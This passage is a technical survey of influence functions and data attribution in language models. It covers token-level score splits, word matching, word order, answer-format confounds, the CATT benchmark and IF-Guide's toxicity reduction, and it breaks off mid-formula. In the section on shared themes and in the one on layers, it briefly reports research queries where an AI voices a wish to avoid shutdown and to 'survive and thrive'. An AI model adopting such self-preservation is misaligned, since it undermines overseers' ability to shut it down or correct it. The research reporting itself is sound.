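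The result also depends on how the score is split. Grosse and colleagues apply the ratio to contributions by position. If the 0.30 from the loss on "hydrogen" is divided equally among the positions of "water", "composed" and "of", the ratio drops to 0.43, and the passage passes even though it states the fact only once. Splitting by position can thus keep a document with a single decisive answer from failing. It can also make a document fail when the gradients from many tokens' losses flow back to one position.

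Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that useful influence can be concentrated. They taught a model invented facts and found that the evidence in each training document lay in a small number of tokens. Keeping only the ten highest token scores helped identify the right documents. This shows that concentration alone is a poor sign of irrelevance, but not that the filter would have removed those documents, because ten equal contributions would give a ratio of 0.32.

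A researcher could separate the two explanations by recomputing the contributions with a new curvature sample and a different damping value. If a token's large share of the score disappears, it was probably an error. If large shares remain, the researcher could train the model further on sparse documents, whose scores come mostly from a few tokens, and separately on less sparse documents with the same scores, then compare how much each set changes the completion's probability. If the sparse documents raise it by less than their scores predict, the filter would be justified.

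## What token displays show about word matching

A document can get a high influence score because it shares words or formatting with the query, even if the two texts have little meaning in common. In a token display, the strongest colours often fall on the shared words, which makes this surface matching visible in a way the score alone does not. The clearest case is the embedding layer, which adds to a score only when the two texts share a token.

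### Influence through shared words

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, built a version of TracIn from the embedding layer alone. Leaving out the step size and the sum over checkpoints, the score of a training text $d$ for a test text $q$ is

$$I_{\text{emb}}(d, q) = \sum_{w \,\in\, d \,\cap\, q} \nabla_{e_w} L(d)^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_w} L(q),$$

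where $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$ and the sum runs over the words that appear in both texts. A positive score means that training on $d$ lowers the loss on $q$. The words' contributions add up exactly to the score. Each one measures the word's role as an input, not as something to predict.

The formula holds for the classifiers that Yeh and colleagues studied. But some language models reuse the embeddings to compute their output probabilities, so the gradient has entries for absent words too.

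In one example, a classifier judges whether online comments are toxic. A training comment labelled non-toxic includes the words "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and "end it". Its influence score is −9.2 for a toxic test comment that also calls the reader lazy, and "lazy" contributes −7.6 of that. Its score is −3.45 for another toxic test comment, which mentions "the lazy days of summer" and urges the reader to end their life. In that case, "end" contributes −3.12 and "lazy" only −0.25.

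All three comments contain "lazy", but the word contributes 30 times as much in one pair as in the other. The gradient of an embedding passes back through every later layer, so it depends on how the model used the word in that context. Yeh and colleagues also compared the gradients for "not" in pairs of sentences. The similarity was 0.34 for "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 when they replaced the second sentence with one containing "not only".

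Texts that share no ordinary words can still influence each other through the start and end markers that the model adds to every input. To test this, Yeh and colleagues limited the search to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with each test comment. When they removed the comments with the highest embedding scores and retrained the classifier, its predictions still changed. The effect almost disappeared when they left the markers and other common tokens out of the score.

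The researchers also tested whether the method does more than count shared words. For 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the most influential training comments and retrained the model. Its output for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average. When they instead measured text similarity by TF-IDF, a word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight, the fall was 0.067. The gap was much larger on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and a single "not" can reverse the answer. There, a version of the embedding score that uses only the ten largest word gradients in each text produced a fall of 0.198, compared with 0.004 for TF-IDF.

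The embedding layer is probably not the best place to measure influence in larger models. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) added wrong labels to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. For the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, TracIn worked best on the embeddings. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, early or middle attention layers usually did better. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

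### Shared phrases in a small model, shared themes in a large one

Even without the embedding layer, Grosse and colleagues found a great deal of word matching in the smallest of their four models, which has 810 million parameters. In the largest, with 52 billion, the most influential sequences were usually related to the query by theme. Some of the sequences they display are:

| Query | Influential in the 810-million-parameter model | Influential in the 52-billion-parameter model |
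|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant rejects a trade-off, warning of "a race to the bottom" | A comment about parody and misinformation that contains "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing the objectives of AI agents |
| A comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, in which Nickelback becomes the government band | A post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination | A satire about villages that set up border controls after Brexit |
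| A sum about a girl selling clips to her friends | A legal text about the clips on a lift that fell | A worked example that averages numbers of friends |
| A binary search program with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text that repeats A, B and C | A binary search program in another language |

In the heatmap for the Nickelback post, most of the influence falls on the words that the post shares with the query. Without the heatmap, a reader might think that the post's sarcasm had influenced the comic completion, because the post praises the band's "awesome self-similarity". The post's score is 2.570, which would multiply the completion's probability by about 13 if the linear estimate held over such a large change.

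The rest of the ranking fits this reading. In the small model, the 50 most influential sequences for the Bieber query all shared words with it, such as "Nickelback" or "Ball-in-a-cup", but had no deeper connection. In the large model, the top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

The shutdown query followed the same pattern. In the small model, all the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the dialogue. One was a news report about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing". In the large model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

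Translation gives better evidence that large models go beyond word matching. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Shared words can hardly explain this growth, because the texts are in different languages, though the test covered only two queries. The correlations that Kreer and colleagues found between words such as "she" and "elle" also suggest that influence depends on more than spelling.

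A training sequence that shares words with the completion can still be relevant. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for both models contain the needed fact, so they use the same terms. For famous quotations, the top sequences contain near-identical passages at every model size. If a model has memorised the opening of *Anna Karenina*, a researcher wants to find documents that quote it.

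The examples in the table illustrate the trend but don't measure it. Grosse and colleagues skipped five repetitive sequences to reach the text about the lift, and the Java program ranked third even after they filtered out sequences whose scores came from very few tokens. The small model's top 100 sequences for the binary search query still contained real code.

Part of the difference between the models may also come from how well they predicted the completions. The 810-million-parameter model presumably gave a word like "Nickelback" a very low probability in that context, which would make its gradient large. Documents containing the word would then score highly even if the small model represented satire as well as the large one. Comparing influence scores for the same completion with and without its least likely tokens would help separate the two explanations.

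These results also date from 2023, and even the 52-billion-parameter model was far smaller than the leading models of the time. Later work suggests that influence in models of several billion parameters is not mainly word matching. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues, who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported the fact in a query were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Such documents usually share names and terms with the query, so a score based mainly on shared words would probably have ranked more of them in the top 500.

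### Layers and curvature

To see where in the network the matching happens, Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 most influential sequences for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers. In one query, the assistant says its goal is to become superintelligent "in order to survive and thrive". The top sequence for the upper layers is a passage about companies that learn fast enough "to survive and thrive". The top sequence for the middle layers explains why a machine with any fixed goal might disable its own off switch. The top sequence for the lower layers is a speculative article that is about fake video and contains the word "superintelligent".

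The inflation query gave a similar result. The top sequences for the upper and lower layers both contain "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle layers does not contain that phrase, but describes other economic statistics such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence. Influence in the middle layers was also spread over more tokens.

The product formula, which multiplies the similarity of the activations by that of the output gradients, may explain this pattern. In the lower layers, activations depend mostly on the word at that position, so a shared word makes the activation similarity large. In the upper layers, output gradients depend mostly on the next word, so the gradient similarity is larger when the same word follows in both texts. In the middle layers, both factors can reflect more general features, such as the topic of a passage or the kind of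 argument it makes.

Influence in the large model was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. A score computed from the last few layers, as in much earlier work, would therefore tend to favour documents that match the query's wording. Mathematics and programming queries had no clear pattern in the 810-million-parameter model.

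Word matching in the small model doesn't seem to come from a crude approximation of the curvature. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 sequences by their influence on the inflation query in the 810-million-parameter model. With EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 sequences contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". With plain gradient dot products, only 10 did, and the top sequence was about airbags and damaged cars.

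The more accurate score therefore matched more words. This evidence comes from one query, and one of the three keywords, "measure", appears in many kinds of text. But a good method should find the right terms for a simple factual query. Most of the dot product's top 50 sequences were unrelated to inflation, so its lack of keyword matches doesn't mean it found deeper relationships.

### Word order

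Influence functions are sensitive to word order, unlike BM25, which gives a document the same score whatever order its words are in. In the top sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues noticed that a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. In the larger models the phrasing varied a lot, but the order stayed the same.

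They tested this with invented facts, so that the model could not already know the answer. One query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote a series of training sentences and computed the influence of each one on the completion:

- Sentences that reworded the fact kept a high influence, as long as the name came after the description of the office.
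- Removing the name brought the influence close to zero, and changing the meaning of the sentence reduced it.
- Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced the influence considerably.
- Removing the description of the office from this reversed sentence made no further difference.

In the last comparison, deleting the office from the reversed sentence left the sentence's score unchanged. The deletion would have lowered the score if the sentence had taught the model anything about who held the office, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. A second invented fact, that a substance called gleem is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same results.

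Splitting the document's score by loss term helps explain the effect. In the original order, the document trains the model to predict "Zorald Pfaff" after a description of the office, which is the same task as in the query. The reversed sentence contains the same words and states the same fact, but it trains the model to predict the name without that description, and then to predict the office from the name.

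The effect extends beyond short facts to translation. For a query that gives an English passage and then its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 sequences also had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the two languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. The reduction was smaller in the one example they print in full, from 0.116 to 0.030. A version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so most of the remaining 0.030 probably came from the Mandarin alone.

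They propose a mechanism based on what a transformer's different layers do. The lowest layers begin processing the words the model has already read, and the upper layers form its detailed predictions of the next word. In the query, the lower layers represent "the first President" and the upper layers produce "George Washington". If a training document puts the name first, the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers produce the office. These layers have separate weights, so an update that links the name to the office doesn't directly create a link from the office to the name.

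The influence scores don't test this hypothesis. It seems to predict that reversing the order would matter less in a network that uses the same weights in several layers, which researchers could check.

Because influence scores are local, Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might still learn to use facts in both directions over a full training run. A reversed sentence with a low score may therefore have taught the model something. To find every source of a fact, researchers should also search by keyword, because BM25 would find the reversed sentence as easily as the original.

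### Connectives and syntax in reasoning data

Later studies found that influence can also follow the style or layout of a text. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems with long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Their measurement function was the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. They took the 100 most influential training examples, split each example's score by loss term, and highlighted the top 5% of tokens.

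In mathematics, the highlighted tokens were mostly words that connect steps in an argument, such as "Wait", "However", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". In programming, they were mostly headings, the marks that open a block of code, and the syntax of function definitions. Opening phrases such as "Okay, so I" were often highlighted too. Kou and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends more on logical connections and programming more on explicit structure.

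The measurement function favours this result, though the conclusion may still be right. Suppose all 100 answers contain "Therefore" but only one is about palindromes. Averaging the gradients keeps a component common to all the answers at full size but shrinks a component found in only one to a hundredth. Training tokens that help the model learn a common style will therefore tend to score higher than tokens that help it learn any particular piece of mathematics.

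Connectives are also often hard to predict, which makes their gradients larger regardless of what they contribute to the reasoning. Comparing each highlighted connective with other tokens of similar probability would show whether it has more influence than its low probability explains.

Many of the worked solutions reach a correct answer and then look for another approach. A retraining experiment gives some evidence that these later passages matter. Kou and colleagues had a language model cut them from the training data and fine-tuned the Qwen model again. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on 500 mathematics problems, and from 33.8% to 32.0% on programming problems. Words like "Alternatively" presumably introduce many of the passages, but the experiment also removed whole sentences of mathematics, so it doesn't show that the highlighted words themselves were responsible for the drop.

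### The format of the answer

In most data, subject and format go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, often use multiple-choice questions. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates the two by rewriting five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes:

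- True/False and Yes/No
- a choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- an answer in JSON, a structured data format

This produces 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each one, the study computes the gradient of the loss on the answer and measures the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two datasets. Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers the average, so it divides by how similar the gradients are within each dataset:

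$$\tilde{c}(A, B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A, B)}{\sqrt{c_A \, c_B}}.$$

Here $\hat{c}(A, B)$ is the average cosine between examples from datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each dataset. If the average cosine is 0.06 between two datasets and 0.15 within each, the corrected alignment is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4.

Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected alignment was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same answer format. It was near zero for the same benchmark in formats from different classes, about the same as for datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format. Format had a larger effect than benchmark at every checkpoint tested, from early pretraining to the finished models.

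The study leaves out the embedding layer and the output layer's weights so that shared answer words can't directly make two gradients similar. The words can still have an indirect effect, because backpropagation starts from the error in the predicted token, and two answers of "B" can therefore produce similar gradients in the layers below. The similarity within each class is better evidence that structure matters. Gradients aligned strongly for answers labelled A–D and 1–4, although these labels share no symbols. Searching for shared words would not find this kind of surface matching.

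The near-zero result for shared benchmarks shows that gradients don't group together by benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about whether a document stating a fact would align with a query about that fact. Two questions from a general-knowledge benchmark may be about astronomy and football, and training on one should help little with the other. Each comparison between datasets averages 4,096 pairs of examples, and at most 64 of those pairs can involve the same question, so the average mostly reflects pairs of different questions.

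The study also uses the gradient of the whole answer and doesn't split it by token. In a multiple-choice question, the answer may be a single letter, and the science or history is all in the prompt, which adds no loss terms. In JSON, the brackets and the field name are the same in every answer, while the value changes. A token split could show whether the alignment between JSON datasets comes only from the fixed brackets and field name or also from the values.

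### Format in the selections made by LESS

The same pattern appears in data that researchers have already selected for training. LESS chooses fine-tuning examples by cosine similarity, and its developers released its selections for three target benchmarks, each containing the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* used a set of rules to sort these examples by answer format. The rules agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples.

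| Target benchmark | Its own format | Share of the pool | Selected at | Approximate share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times its pool share | 3% |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

All three selections favour the target's own format, but a format that is rare in the pool can have a high ratio and still be a small share of the selection. MMLU has the highest ratio, yet letter answers make up only about 3% of its selection. Long free-form answers change more, from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the MMLU selection. The BBH ratio depends on how reasoning examples are labelled, and drops from 2.4 to 1.7 if every example from the pool's main source of reasoning data counts as step-by-step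 reasoning.

### Confound or real influence

Format matching is a confound if the researcher wants to know which documents taught the model a fact or skill, but it isn't necessarily an error in the influence score. The score estimates how much a document raises the probability of the completion, including its format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* acknowledges that examples in the right format often improve benchmark results.

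Suppose the correct completion is "B". The model answers with a letter 40% of the time, and when it does, it chooses B 70% of the time, so the completion has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. One document teaches the model to answer with letters and raises the 40% to 80%, which doubles the completion's probability and adds 0.69 to its log-probability. Another document teaches the model the relevant science and raises the 70% to 90%, which adds only 0.25. An accurate influence score would rank the first document higher, even though it taught the model nothing about which letter is correct.

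Both documents really influence the completion, so a better approximation to the curvature won't necessarily change their order. The researcher could instead measure the difference between the log-probabilities of B and a wrong letter. In this example, the format document raises both log-probabilities equally, so its influence on the difference is zero. The science document's influence on the difference is still positive.

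*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used a measurement function of this kind and found much less word matching, even in models with only 67 million parameters. It measured how strongly the model preferred the correct sentence in pairs that differ in a small grammatical detail. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, it excluded training sentences that matched a filter for the phenomenon, then selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

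These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did. Their average BM25 scores were 1.15 to 1.33 times those of random sentences with the same length and similar word frequencies. But they met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon much more often, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Removing them and retraining also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. The BM25 selection shared much more vocabulary with the test sentences, so word overlap can't explain the larger effect of the influential sentences.

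This makes it unlikely that small models are limited to learning from matching words. The 810-million-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied was 12 times larger, yet its top documents often shared little more than a phrase with the query. The two studies differ in many ways, including their training data and how they normalise scores, but the measurement function is probably an important reason for the contrast. When the two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, a document that only makes those words more likely raises both log-probabilities, so its score rises little. The log-probability of a long completion depends on every phrase in it, so a document can score highly by making any one of them more likely.

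## Choosing which training tokens count

An ordinary influence score weights every training token's contribution equally. Once researchers have the separate contributions, they can combine them differently, for example by keeping only the largest, and rank documents by the result. They can also change the training so that a model learns from only some of a document's tokens.

### A benchmark of invented facts

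Tests of attribution methods give conflicting results on whether BM25 beats influence functions. Yu and colleagues point out that these tests differ in many ways at once, which makes the conflict hard to explain. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) changes one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tune the open language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so it can only have learned the answers from the fine-tuning documents.

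Each fact in the function task pairs a made-up function with the single value it returns for every input. The function's name and its value are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are about 140 words long and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query consists of a prompt, such as "The output of f2(67) is", and a one-token answer. No document contains the words "the output of" or uses an input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a string from them.

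In the routing task, a rule sends each object in a category to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one property. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query describes a new combination of properties for a "valise", a word that none of the documents use.

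Yu and colleagues vary the number of facts and the number of documents that state each one, from 1 to 50. In the function task, they can also add distractors. For every document about the function f2, they add a line such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", which copies the wording of the query and ends in the correct answer but concerns a different function.

For each query, a method ranks all the training documents. If $N$ documents state the fact, recall is the fraction of them that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked. With 50 facts, a random ranking has a recall of 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

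### Repetition, distractors and BM25

Most gradient methods did badly. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for gradient dot products never exceeded 0.12. With distractors, TRAK and gradient dot products found almost nothing, and EK-FAC's recall averaged 0.06. On the routing task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts mattered less.

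BM25 had a recall of 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and averaged 0.96 with them. The benchmark is easy for BM25 because a function's name appears in the query and in every document about that function, and the routing documents share their property words with the query. Yu and colleagues say that future datasets should remove this shortcut. Still, the gradient methods missed a link between query and document that was plain in the text.

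Changing the number of documents per fact also changes how often the model sees each document. Every model without distractors trains for about 1,000 steps, so it sees each document 200 times when there is one per fact but only four times when there are 50. Some of the fall in recall could come from fewer passes over each document.

A distractor's high score may also be partly justified, because the distractor trains the model to produce the correct answer after almost the same words as the query, which probably makes that answer more likely. The benchmark counts the distractor as a mistake because the distractor contains no information about the function in the query. Recall therefore measures how well a method finds the documents that state a fact, which is a narrower task than finding everything that influenced the answer.

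### Dilution

Yu and colleagues split the scores by position and found that the evidence in a document lay in a few tokens. Averaging over the whole document mixes these tokens with hundreds of irrelevant ones, an effect they call dilution.

For example, if ten tokens in a 240-token document contribute 0.30 each and the other contributions cancel out, the document's total is 3.00 and its average is 0.0125 per token. A 12-token distractor with a total of only 0.24 averages 0.02, so it ranks higher by average.

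Cross-entropy makes this worse because its factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, gives little weight to a fact that the model has learned well. In one routing document, the object names had the highest cross-entropy scores, although they are irrelevant to the answer. The document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, even though it states the rule that the query is about.

### The negative log-odds loss

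To remove the factor, Yu and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the negative log-odds loss when they compute influence scores. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The loss is

$$L_{\text{nlo}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Both losses depend on the parameters only through $p$, and the chain rule gives

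$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{nlo}} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p.$$

Therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}.$$

The log-odds gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient, but it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. In the earlier example with a three-token vocabulary, the cross-entropy gradient at the logits was about 90 times longer for the unlikely token than for the likely one. With log-odds, the lengths are 1.25 and 1.23.

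*TRAK* (2023) introduced log-odds to attribution. It starts from logistic regression, where it attributes the raw logit, which equals the log-odds and is linear in the parameters. For language models, it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of the document's tokens, which roughly restores the cross-entropy weighting.

Yu and colleagues found that this multiplier was very harmful when there were distractors. The model had memorised the documents that state the facts, so their multipliers were only 0.007 to 0.009. It predicted the distractors less well, so their multipliers were 0.17 to 0.20. This weighted the distractors roughly 20 to 30 times more heavily.

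### The top-k rule

The top-k rule deals with dilution by averaging only the $k$ highest token scores in a document. With the log-odds loss, the procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of the log-odds loss on the query's answer token and multiply it by the inverse curvature. The curvature estimate still uses cross-entropy, because the model trained on that loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-odds loss on a training document, keeping the part that arises at each position separate.
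3. Take the inner product of each part with the result of step 1, which gives a score for every position.
4. Average the $k$ highest scores. Yu and colleagues usually set $k$ to 10.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every document and rank the documents by their averages.

For gradient dot products, step 1 leaves out the curvature. In the invented example above, the 240-token document now scores 0.30 and the distractor about 0.02.

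The rule ignores negative contributions as long as a document has at least $k$ positive ones. A document that strongly helps the answer at ten positions and strongly hurts it at ten others gets the same score as one that only helps. This is reasonable for finding documents that state a fact, but the score no longer describes the document's net effect.

### What each change adds

The table gives the recall of gradient dot products with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact:

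| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Changing the loss is enough to solve the function task when there are no distractors, but when there are, gradient dot products also need the top-k rule. Much of the rule's benefit in that case comes from not dividing by document length, since a distractor has about 12 tokens and an ordinary document about 250. With the log-odds loss, recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact was 0.05 when Yu and colleagues averaged all the token scores, 0.85 when they added them, and 0.99 when they used only the top ten.

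Differences in document length can't explain all of the top-k rule's gains, though. On the function task without distractors, where all the documents are of similar length, the rule raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89 even with cross-entropy.

Changing the loss also changes which tokens score highest. In the routing document that had ranked 1,499th, the largest contributions moved from the object names to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document rose to 12th. On the function task without distractors, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring positions as in the whole document, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times with cross-entropy.

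Yu and colleagues applied both changes to six attribution methods. Averaged over all tasks and dataset sizes, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Gradient dot products gained the most. TrackStar, the method introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, gained the least. With distractors, the top-k rule slightly lowered TrackStar's recall. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to unit length, and Yu and colleagues suspect that this still favours short documents.

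Even with both changes, EK-FAC, the best gradient method on the routing task, had an average recall of only 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25. BM25 also ranks 5,000 documents in seconds, while the job that produced the EK-FAC scores and two simpler sets of scores took about 39 hours on one GPU.

### Removing documents and retraining

CATT doesn't show whether the highest-ranked documents caused the answers, because Yu and colleagues didn't remove those documents and retrain the models. They did run that test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark that contains sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Each training example hides part of a sentence, such as a name, and the model learns to fill it in.

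They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million of these examples and picked 50 facts it had learned. For each attribution method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts, then retrained the model with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly, and the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

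| Method | Original loss, all tokens | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

TRAK's original score is log-odds with the multiplier, and changing the loss means dropping the multiplier. TRAK has no top-10 version because its random projection mixes all the positions. The new loss helped all three methods by a wide margin. The top-k rule changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, including when fewer examples were removed. FTRACE-TREX has no short distractors, and its examples are single sentences, so there is probably much less dilution to correct.

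The benchmark also marks which training examples state each fact. It marks 11,522 examples for the 50 facts, and removing all of them lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25 selected 76% of them, and removing its selection lowered accuracy by 15 points. The log-odds selections contained at most 28% of them, but removing those selections lowered accuracy more. A method can therefore be poor at finding statements of a fact and still be good at finding the data that the model's answer depends on.

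Part of the explanation is that the selected examples affect more than one fact. Removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kind. Yu and colleagues report that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the general pattern of an answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* similarly found that many influential passages strengthened the model's priors about common names or types of relation without stating the fact.

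### Does the new score still estimate influence?

The original influence score estimates what happens when a document gets a little more weight in training. The model trained on cross-entropy, so swapping in the log-odds gradient changes the estimate. If $a_t$ is a training token's share in the split by loss term, the new document score is

$$\sum_t \frac{a_t}{1-p_t}.$$

A token with probability 0.5 counts twice as much as before, and a token with probability 0.99 counts 100 times as much. The score is now the influence of a document with reweighted tokens, so it no longer gives the change in log-probability from one extra copy of the real document.

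In CATT, using the log-odds loss on the query does not change how documents rank. The answer is a single token, so the loss scales every document's score by the same factor.

Whether the reweighting is a mistake depends on the question. Cross-entropy is right for a small change around the final parameters. It is also right for logistic regression trained to its minimum, where removing an example the model predicts confidently normally changes the solution very little.

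A language model retrained without a document, however, might never learn to predict tokens that the original model predicts confidently. Cross-entropy at the original model's final parameters gives those tokens almost no weight, as in the earlier example of "hydrogen". The log-odds loss restores that weight, which would explain why it works better in the retraining test.

But the log-odds loss can't distinguish between tokens the model learned from this document and tokens it would have predicted anyway. If the model predicts "York" after "New" with probability 0.99, that token's contribution also grows a hundredfold. Neither test examines this problem closely, because in CATT the model has memorised nearly all of each document, and in FTRACE-TREX Yu and colleagues score only the hidden words. In ordinary pretraining text, many confident predictions come from spelling, grammar and stock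 phrases, so the log-odds loss might add a lot of noise there.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* gives a reason for caution, since it compared several functions and found that gradients of the ordinary loss worked best. However, it used log-odds only with a correction factor, so it didn't test log-odds alone. It attributes TRAK's poor results partly to applying that correction to whole examples instead of single tokens.

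CATT is also limited to one-token answers. In a longer completion, using log-odds on the query would give the most predictable words more weight. For example, "Washington" after "George" would count about as much as "George", which may not be what the researcher wants to explain. A mask on the completion's tokens would let the researcher choose which ones to count.

How to set $k$ is also unsettled. The best value was larger for routing rules than for functions, and outside a benchmark there are no known correct documents to tune it on.

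### IF-Guide's token scores

Token scores can also determine what a model learns. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used them to reduce the toxic text that language models produce, such as insults, threats and sexual content.

The first experiment used ordinary influence scores for whole documents. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens of web text, then retrained without the documents that had the most influence on toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions.

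One problem was that influential documents often contained common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that have nothing to do with toxicity. IF-Guide cancels their influence by subtraction. It averages the query gradients of about 20,000 toxic completions to get $\bar{g}_{\text{tox}}$, and those of about 64,000 harmless ones to get $\bar{g}_{\text{safe}}$. The score of training token $d_t$ is

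$$S_t = (\bar{g}_{\text{tox}} - \bar{g}_{\text{safe}})^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}),$$

with EK-FAC supplying the curvature.

If learning to predict "the" in some sentence has an influence of 0.20 on both toxic and harmless completions, the token's score is zero. An insult with an influence of 0.30 on toxic completions and 0.02 on harmless ones scores 0.28. The formula splits influence by loss term, which suits IF-Guide because IF-Guide later changes the loss on those same tokens.

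### How IF-Guide selects tokens

Coalson and colleagues report that simply taking the tokens with the highest scores didn't work well. IF-Guide instead selects them as follows:

1. It marks every token whose score is in the top 1% of the whole training set.
2. For each document, it counts the marked tokens and adds up their scores. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across the documents and takes their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.
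3. Starting with the document that has the highest mean, it selects the marked tokens and one neighbour on each side of them.
4. It stops at 20 million tokens, which is 2% of the training data.

Ranking by document follows the observation by Grosse and colleagues that documents whose influence comes from very few tokens often look irrelevant. The top-k rule does nearly the opposite and gives a high rank to documents in which a few tokens hold all the evidence. This can suit a researcher tracing a fact, who may need to find the one sentence that states it. Ranking by document can suit IF-Guide, which targets a general kind of text with many examples, so it can still work if it misses some. A long, ordinary article with a single threat in it would rank low, and IF-Guide might reach its limit before getting to it.

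The number of neighbouring tokens selected matters a great deal. Coalson and colleagues generate 25 short completions for each prompt and measure toxicity as the share of prompts with at least one completion that a classifier labels toxic. For Pythia-410M, toxicity was 0.43 with no neighbours, 0.09 with one on each side and 0.45 with two on each side. They suggest that selecting two takes in too much harmless text. The sharp reversal is still surprising, and they didn't repeat their runs to measure how much results vary by chance, because training is expensive.

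### Penalising the selected tokens

During training, the model raises the probability of ordinary tokens as usual and lowers the probability of the selected ones. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the loss is

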